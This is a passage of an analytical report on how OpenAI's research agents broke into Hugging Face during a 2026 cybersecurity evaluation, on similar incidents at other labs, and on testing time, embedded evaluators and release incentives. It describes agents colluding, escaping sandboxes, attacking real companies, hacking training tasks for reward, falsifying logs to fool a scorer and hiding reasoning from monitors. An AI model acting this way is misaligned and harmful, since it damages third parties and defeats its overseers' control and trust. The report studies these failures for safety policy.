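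Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting those flags. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained a flag the wrong way, though OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this supposed scorer worked.

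Hugging Face reached a simpler conclusion from its own records. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's view that the agent expected to find solutions at Hugging Face and that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation. OpenAI also describes agents looking for solutions online. METR's account probably deserves more weight, because its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, though they left much of the reading to AI tools they describe as often unreliable. If METR is right, hiding the answers better wouldn't have prevented the attack.

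Asking a model to hack a test target is different from asking it to hack a company, and the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They still joined in because it might help the other agents. Of 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part, though some perhaps only briefly. OpenAI called the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

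The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into a system belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used someone's account on another service to store files. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

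### How long OpenAI took to notice

The table measures each event against 20 July, when OpenAI realised that the attackers were its own agents.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents | 69 |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the software service; around this time an internal team sees some of this activity | 55 |
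| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the evaluation continue | 23 |
| 5 July | The service has crashed, and responders find that agents had taken control of it | 15 |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | 13 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | 12 |
| 11 July | The break-in at Hugging Face begins | 9 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off | 7 |
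| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | 4 |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation | 1 |

Hugging Face needed about two days to notice and shut out the agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company could tell that an AI system was attacking it, but not whose system it was, and reported the matter to law enforcement. When staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, safety filters blocked the requests because they contained attack code, so staff had to use an openly available model on the company's own computers.

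On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later was for a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's internal systems, which they hadn't needed for the earlier break-in. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found some Hugging Face credentials and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. That was how OpenAI found out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

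The discovery therefore depended a good deal on luck. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, the company might have taken much longer to make the connection. By the time it did, the attack had been over for a week. Hugging Face had closed its systems, and many of the agents' runs had ended together early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish.

Stopping the agents also took time. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began shutting down the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), these included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

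The response to the alert of 27 June is harder to excuse. The alert came fairly quickly, within a day of the agents taking control of the software service. The responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were passing messages and moving around the network, but the on-call staff then advised that the run didn't need to stop. This may have been an easy mistake, since the agents were supposed to be hacking. The responders repaired the service on 5 July, but the leaders in charge of incidents still didn't understand what the message board meant, and the tests were running again two days later. OpenAI took more than three weeks to respond adequately.

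OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything running on the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, so the company had been wrong for six days about what it was running. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August the company also paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety.

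### Signs in training that a product test would have missed

When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that the behaviour had grown over time. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and also earned a reward.

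During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed systems outside their task more and more often. They sent each other unauthorised messages at a fairly steady rate, but serious cases, such as sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

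A test of the finished product could easily have missed the problem. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave models the system prompt and tools of Codex, its commercial coding agent, and ran ExploitGym again. The models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its level in the research set-up. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result, but it fits the earlier point that a model and a product built on it can behave very differently. OpenAI also let the agents in its tests reason for longer than customers' agents can, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. This kind of internal test was therefore more dangerous than ordinary use of the product would have been.

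Investigators can't fully trust the agents' logs either. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which an agent had falsified the record of something it did. All the examples METR saw were small trials, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the monitors read a different record from the one METR received.

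Almost everything known about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly everything it read dates from 7 July or later. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response and the earlier incidents in training. Three investigators spent six days at the company and couldn't run the research model themselves. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although METR says that any removal important to the conclusions is noted.

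METR has argued for investigations that go further by examining whether the model learned the misbehaviour in particular training runs and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Similar failures elsewhere

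OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached hadn't noticed anything.

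The failures therefore went undetected for up to about three months, then took a day to find once somebody looked. Spot checks wouldn't have helped much, because only six of the 141,006 runs were bad. A person who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment. A model that has been told it is offline has some reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise.

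This defence is weakest for Claude Opus 4.7. In all four of its runs, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company it was attacking was real, but continued the attack. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, before the public registry's security systems removed it. The model had noted early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model also broke into a company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the target was real. Anthropic sees these results as a hint that newer models behave better, but acknowledges that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish this.

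Two other large developers had similar cases. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists, under 5 August, a case in which Meta's Muse model hacked another company. Meta blamed a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular, so two developers had trouble with the same contractor. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a test in May. Google disclosed this about four months later, on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, but may have known much sooner. A case involving a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, happened in June, was discovered in August and became public in September.

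Outsiders who notice an attack may still be unable to tell where it came from. When AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the research lab Transluce saw tactics like those of OpenAI's agents but wouldn't confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. Only the developer has the logs that could settle this, so outside monitoring can't easily replace the developer's own.

OpenAI's monitoring had become much faster by the autumn. On 20 September an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions and sent a query to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. That was a real improvement on nine days, although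 this incident was simpler and of a kind OpenAI was by then looking for, and the agent still reached the internet before anyone could react.

### Putting checks earlier

After the Hugging Face incident, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argued in response that outside testing should take place during training. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. He added that a capable misaligned model will already cause harm in training or internal tests.

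The evidence from 2026 mostly supports him but complicates his remedy, because the agents attacked Hugging Face during a safety test. Testing for misbehaviour means giving a model the opportunity to misbehave, so testers who start earlier also need secure containment earlier. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier tests, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a box that will hold something much smarter than the people building the box.

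The earliest possible check comes before training starts. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and KTVU reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Such a delay lets a developer repair its sandboxes before there is a new model to put in them, but it can't reveal anything about the new model's tendencies, which don't exist yet.

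#### Monitoring during training and tests

During training, the main safeguard is monitoring the agents' actions. OpenAI already had software that read models' chains of thought, but the company used it mainly to monitor staff's use of coding agents and less to monitor research runs, where the Hugging Face incident took place. It has since extended the monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its leading models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors check for signs of behaviour such as deception, data theft or attempts to bypass a safeguard.

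After the incident OpenAI also introduced its rule that responders should pause an activity unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. On 27 June the alert was genuine and the responders knew what had caused it, so this rule would have required them to stop the run. A firm default of pausing seems at least as valuable here as a better detector. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert, and on clearer rules about who may decide to stop or restart them.

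Monitoring will probably get harder. The agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote openly about their plans, including their plans to deceive the scorer, so software that read their reasoning had plenty of evidence to work with. GPT-6 Astra writes less and controls its written reasoning better. A monitor that performs well on the July records may do worse on the next model, even if that model behaves the same way.

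OpenAI plans to set thresholds for misbehaviour during reinforcement learning. A serious enough sign of misbehaviour would lead to immediate containment, and a lesser one would lead to a repair before the next run. OpenAI will also run alignment evaluations on models it never intends to release, including those it uses to train other models. This closes a gap, because the model responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack was one that OpenAI never intended to release.

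#### Before and during use by staff

A developer can also review a model's alignment before its own staff start to use it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, describes such a review. A review at this stage would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still testing. It also has all the weaknesses of other alignment tests, including the model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

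Some failures will therefore show up only once staff are using the model, as OpenAI found with the long-horizon research model that posted its results to GitHub. According to its July 2026 account, the company built new tests from those failures before restoring the model in a limited form. This is staged deployment with employees as the first group. It worked reasonably well because the company could withdraw the model quickly and the early failures did little harm.

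Developers can also write a risk assessment for internal use, which would need to cover what the model can reach, how much damage it could do before someone stopped it, and who has the authority to stop it. Laws on risk assessment have tended to start from products. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that his company has long advocated risk assessments for commercially released models. A rule limited to those models would not have covered OpenAI's research model. Amodei now proposes legislation that would also include testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, and speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

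That last concern is the reason for another of Anthropic's experiments, a 14-day wait before a new model helps to build its successor. A faulty model that writes training code or chooses training data for the next one could pass on its fault before anyone notices. Two weeks would have been enough for OpenAI to trace the break-in at Hugging Face, which took nine days. It would have been far too short for Anthropic's April incidents, unless someone had used the time to read the transcripts. The benefit depends on how closely people examine the model during the wait.

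### Staff who doubt that some models can be released

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reports that many people at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who told her that the models had proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety.

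Readers can't easily check these claims, because the sources are unnamed and the article presents no transcripts or measurements to support their account of the models. "Difficult to control" might describe a model that escapes its sandbox every week or one that did so once. People who are alarmed may also be more willing to talk to a reporter than colleagues who aren't, so the number of sources doesn't show how common the view is.

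Parts of the account match what the companies have published. Mills's sources describe models that show less of their reasoning, which OpenAI has reported of Astra. The sources also go further, describing models that hide their reasoning entirely or write a false "cover story" for their monitors. The closest published result is probably OpenAI's test of Astra with health questions, though the sources may have been describing a later model.

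An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson cited the delay in training a recent model and said the company might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson addressed whether particular models had been uncontrollable in tests.

Some people in this debate would keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only limited access to what they can do. That would reduce misuse by the public and limit the number of people a faulty model could reach. It would do much less about the failures of 2026, most of which happened in the companies' own tests and training. Anthropic's spokesperson made the same objection: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An internal model might even get less scrutiny, because it would have no customers to report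 its faults and the company might never publish a system card for it.

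## How much time and access testers get

OpenAI and Anthropic could search their complete records and still took days or months to notice what their models had done. Outside testers have to judge a new model with much less information, and several have had less than a week.

### Published testing periods

The best-known figures come from an April 2025 Financial Times article. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside said they now got "just days" for evaluations that would normally take months. OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4, and some worrying capabilities had been discovered only after two months. Testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model OpenAI was about to release. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* gives much the same account,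 citing the Financial Times.

The Washington Post had similarly reported in July 2024 that OpenAI squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. Two years later, Axios reported that some testers were getting days with a new model instead of weeks.

Some figures for 2026 come from named organisations. METR lists two exercises of three weeks each, in which its staff looked for weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack at first had only two days at OpenAI, which then invited them back twice. METR also spent 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic develops its models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

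| What testers examined | Time | Source and date | Who gave the figure | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 before release | 6 months | TechBriefly, April 2025 | Unnamed people | Capability |
| GPT-4o before release | About a week | Washington Post, July 2024 | Unnamed people | Capability |
| o3 before release | Under a week | TechBriefly, April 2025 | Unnamed people | Capability |
| New models, not named | Days instead of weeks | Axios, July 2026 | Unnamed people | Capability |
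| Anthropic's monitoring of agents | 3 weeks | METR, March 2026 | METR | Alignment |
| The Hugging Face attack | 6 days on site | Mother Jones, November 2026 | Outside investigators | Alignment |
| GPT-6 Astra before release | 3 days | GPT-6 Astra's system card, 2026 | Apollo | Alignment |
| OpenAI's monitoring of agents | 3 weeks | METR, October 2026 | METR | Alignment |
| Anthropic's pace of development | 11 weeks | The Indian Express, November 2026 | METR | Capability |

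The evidence that testing time fell from months to days comes entirely from unnamed people, although three newsrooms found such people separately. It is also mostly about testing for dangerous capabilities, such as help with making a bioweapon. The figures for alignment testing come from named organisations, but there is no older figure to compare them with. We can therefore be fairly sure that some alignment testers get very little time before a release, but much less sure that they used to get more. Apart from GPT-4's six months, every period of three weeks or longer was for work that wasn't holding up a launch.

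An alignment test probably needs more time than a capability test of the same size, because the tester also has to find out why the model misbehaved.

### What a shorter test leaves out

The next table is a hypothetical schedule, in days, for a small outside team. It assumes that the team already has its scenarios and finds one serious problem in the first round.

| Step | 30 days | 10 days | 3 days |
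|---|---|---|---|
| Connect to the model and check the test software | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Run the fixed evaluations and automated audits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Read flagged transcripts and discard false alarms | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Reproduce the problem and look for its cause | 4 | 4 | – |
| Write new scenarios to follow up surprises | 5 | – | – |
| Wait while the developer retrains the model | 7 | – | – |
| Retest the repaired model on old and new scenarios | 4 | – | – |
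| Test the exact version customers will get, with its tools and safeguards | 3 | – | – |
| Write up the results | 3 | 2 | ½ |

With ten days, the team can tell the developer that the problem is real and roughly what causes it. It can't check the fix, so the developer has to judge alone whether it worked, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. The team also has no time to investigate anything unexpected. Even in the 30-day version, it might miss a problem like GPT-4's, which took testers two months to find.

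After three days, the team either has some suspicious transcripts that nobody has reproduced or has found none, which is hard to interpret. Apollo was in roughly this position with GPT-6 Astra, because it had no time to explain the model's low rates of misbehaviour.

Real teams overlap some of these steps. They can start testing a checkpoint while the developer is still training the model, which may gain them weeks. Checkpoints can also show how a tendency changes during training, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes a comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with its pre-release checkpoints. But results from a checkpoint may not hold for the released version, so testers still need to check the final model. TechBriefly's list of shortcomings at OpenAI in 2025 included testing less advanced versions than the ones released. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that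 works on AI risk, OpenAI said that the outside assessors of o3 had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Both accounts could be accurate if the final candidates arrived with only a few days left.

### What automation speeds up

OpenAI replied in 2025 that automated tools helped it keep testing properly. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

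That reply is stronger now than it was in April 2025, when Petri wasn't available. A tool like Petri can work through hundreds of scenarios without a person typing the messages, and software can rerun every old test on a repaired model. If automation cut the running, reading and retesting in the calendar above from seven days to one, and halved the four days spent reproducing the problem, the 30 days would become 22. A developer could reasonably claim to do a month's testing in about three weeks, but these savings would not justify cutting it to three days.

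Most of the remaining time goes to retraining the model, following up surprises and checking the final version. AI may shorten some of this too, since it can already devise fixes for well-understood failures. Following up surprises is harder to automate because nobody has yet written a test for them.

Reading may speed up less than the calculation assumes. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the output of the AI agents they used for analysis was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. If a person has to check the agents' summaries against the transcripts, the agents save much less time.

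Some failures also take time to develop. The agents at OpenAI began exchanging messages on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face on July 11. A three-day test of those agents might have ended just before the attack began. Running more copies at once wouldn't necessarily have made the attack happen sooner, because agents became more likely to join the message board the longer they had worked.

### What testers can see and publish

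Extra time is of limited use to testers who can't get the evidence they need. Testers often use a model through an API, which takes prompts and returns answers while the weights stay on the developer's computers. With an ordinary API, they therefore can't use importance sampling or suppress the model's awareness of being tested.

The interface may also be slow. Axios reports that testers often share a single connection with a usage cap, which they soon reach. Suppose a team can run 2,000 conversations a day. By the rule of three, it needs 30,000 conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that failures occur at most once in 10,000, which would take 15 days. In three days, it could only establish a limit of one in 2,000. A developer can therefore reduce how much testing gets done by limiting usage, even if the test's dates stay the same.

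Access to the chain of thought varies as well. OpenAI says it has given outside testers early checkpoints and versions with fewer safeguards, and let several organisations read the model's reasoning. Some of these organisations found signs of deliberate underperformance or scheming that they might have missed in the answers alone. In June 2026 METR had API access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. But when Apollo later compared Sol with Astra, it couldn't read Sol's reasoning.

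Internal records may be better evidence of a model's tendencies than anything a tester can provoke in a week, as OpenAI's training records were after the Hugging Face attack. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and private information on how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than tied to releases, so testers don't have to meet launch dates, but a new model could come out between rounds.

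METR also reviews developers' risk reports. These reviews can be thorough but late. Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was dated 11 February 2026, and METR (2026) published its review on 12 March, when the model was already on sale. METR's reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report came out on 20 October and 5 November.

Developers can also restrict what testers publish, though they sometimes let unwelcome findings through. METR examined Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account, but the published version still described the model's cheating. In May, METR (2026) also published its view that a section of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that testers face a less visible pressure too, because companies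 give access voluntarily and testers "have to stay on their good side". He thought this led to the short testing periods and limited connections.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise for his company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as outsiders with access comparable to an employee's, who can watch a model develop in training, follow decisions about its release and talk directly to staff. In principle this gives evaluators more time and access, because they can gather evidence for months before a product is ready to launch.

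#### Anthropic

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting company Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, though Anthropic thinks pooled or government money should eventually replace these payments. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the developers they examine. Accenture appears to fail that condition, because Anthropic (2025) had announced a commercial partnership in December 2025 under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude.

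METR is a better fit because it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, although critics object to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Withholding the architecture could matter for alignment, given the worry that new designs may make a model's reasoning impossible to read.

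Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes this as the highest of three levels of access, which only METR had. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, had the lowest level and needed Anthropic's approval to publish.

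#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own arrangements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether training encouraged models to work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers.

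Four months is much better than the three days Apollo had with Astra, but assessors still have much less access than an employee. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

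Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

The critics seem right that OpenAI hasn't delivered what Altman promised. How much this matters depends on what the assessors want to find out. Apollo mostly needs checkpoints, training data and records of flagged behaviour to learn whether training rewarded subversion, and OpenAI has agreed to provide a selection of these. An assessor who wants to learn whether a company acts on warnings needs to hear from people the company might not think to introduce. A team at OpenAI had seen some of the agents' activity in May, nearly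 two months before the company understood what was happening. An outsider restricted to approved staff might never have met that team. thezvi notes that none of the four projects is meant to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

thezvi argues elsewhere that Anthropic has also fallen somewhat short, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. No law yet settles how far those secrets may limit an outside audit, so for now the companies negotiate the terms with the evaluators they have chosen.

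### Testing while development speeds up

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to study how quickly the company improves its models. In findings published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

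A combined index of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change, and thought most of the change came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. In informal polls, staff using the newest internal model estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

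The estimate could be too high, because the index measures tasks whose results are easy to check and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can do little to verify it. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the decision, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster.

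If METR is roughly right, a company's internal models now advance as far during a 30-day test as they used to in 60 days. To limit that advance to what 30 days used to bring, testers would have to finish in 15 days. The true limit could be anywhere from 10 days, if development is three times as fast as before, to 23 days, if it is 1.3 times as fast. In the calendar above, 15 days would leave no time for retraining and retesting.

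Testers may also have more models to examine. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. One team could just about give each of them 30 days. If models arrived twice as often, testing them all would require a second team or less time for each model.

None of this forces a developer to shorten its tests. Anthropic could still give every model a full month of testing, although competition makes each week of waiting more expensive. The AI tools that speed up development could also help testers, but METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which don't include deciding whether a strange transcript shows a new kind of failure.

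Faster development also makes test results go out of date sooner. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, but OpenAI released Astra just ten weeks after Sol. Astra was far better at controlling its written reasoning, so a monitor that had passed its tests on Sol would have needed retesting. A rule that guarantees testers a fixed number of days may therefore protect users less each year. It would be safer to require specific steps, such as retesting the final version, however long they take.

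## Why a company gains by releasing early, and when it does not

A company largely decides for itself how long to test its model. It pays for each extra week of testing, but much of the harm that week might prevent would fall on other people.

### The value of one more week

To the company, another week of testing is worth the chance that it reveals a serious failure, multiplied by the loss the company would then avoid. The week costs whatever profit the company loses by waiting. Testing pays if

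p × L > C,

where p is the chance that the week reveals a serious failure, L is the company's own loss if it releases the model with that failure, and C is the cost of the delay.

Suppose a company thinks one more week of testing has a 2% chance of revealing a failure that would cost it $5 billion in lawsuits, refunds and lost customers. The week is then worth 0.02 × $5 billion = $100 million to the company. Waiting would cost it $150 million, so it releases the model. But if the failure would do $20 billion of damage in total, counting everyone it harms, the week is worth $400 million to society, and the company should keep testing.

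The company in this example assesses the risk carefully and correctly, but still ships because $15 billion of the damage would fall on other people. It would break even if its own loss were $150 million / 0.02 = $7.5 billion, so a law that made it pay for a little over $2.5 billion more of the damage would change its decision.

Society's cost of waiting may be lower or higher than the company's $150 million. If customers buy from a rival during the delay, the company loses their money but they still get a model. But people usually get more value from a product than they pay for it, so a week without a better model may cost users more than it costs the company. In this example, the total cost of waiting would have to exceed $400 million for shipping to be the right choice.

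The hardest number to estimate is p, because a week of testing reveals a failure only if the model has one and the tests can find it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden fault. At the AuditBench success rates of 58% and 22%, p would be 5.8% or 2.2%, and the week would be worth $290 million or $110 million to the company. If the delay costs $150 million, a company with the better tests keeps testing and a company with the worse tests releases its model, even though the two models are equally likely to be faulty.

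In February 2025, shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on a Bloomberg report. Rivals were preparing their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He held the model back for more tests, a decision he called painful because of the pressure from the market. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

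The worry there was dangerous capability rather than misalignment, but the trade-off is the same. The week's delay revealed no reason to stop the release. That doesn't make the delay a mistake, just as a year without a fire doesn't make buying insurance a mistake. But finding nothing makes the next delay harder to defend inside a company, because everyone can see what the company lost by waiting last time.

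### What a delay costs

Anthropic's finances, which it had to disclose in a prospectus before its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, give some idea of the size of C. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, an earlier draft of the prospectus said new models drive customers' usage and revenue, so Anthropic needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old.

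Anthropic's annual revenue varies widely with the period counted. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives $4.59 billion for 2025 and $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026. Revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and about $35 billion over the twelve months to September. Multiplying the third quarter by four gives a run rate of about $67 billion a year, which is the best guide to weekly revenue now, though the company has not yet earned that much in a year. Customers mostly pay by use, and five of them provide about a quarter of the revenue. Growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, according to Yeni Şafak.

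Anthropic takes in about $1.3 billion a week at its third-quarter pace. A delayed launch costs much less than that because the older models stay on sale. If a new model would raise revenue by 10% (an invented figure), each week of delay would cost the company about $130 million in sales. Much of this would be lost profit, because Anthropic has promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers however its business does. So the $150 million in the example is a plausible figure for a large AI company, though no company has published its own estimate.

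A company that waits also risks losing a lead that would be short anyway. The median stay at the top of the capabilities index kept by Epoch AI, a research institute, is about seven weeks. Cheaper rivals are also close behind. Yeni Şafak cites Epoch's estimate that openly available models trail closed ones by about four months, and reports that Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September after a much larger cut by OpenAI. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) also lists investors and the best researchers among the things a company loses by waiting.

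Companies respond to one another quickly. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down. A week later, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September. The rival's launch seems to have affected the timing, though nothing in the report suggests that Anthropic cut its tests short.

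Even when safety work doesn't delay a release, it uses computers, money and researchers that could otherwise go to model development. The Indian Express reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work used 6% of its computing power for AI research and development during a sample week in July.

### The race model

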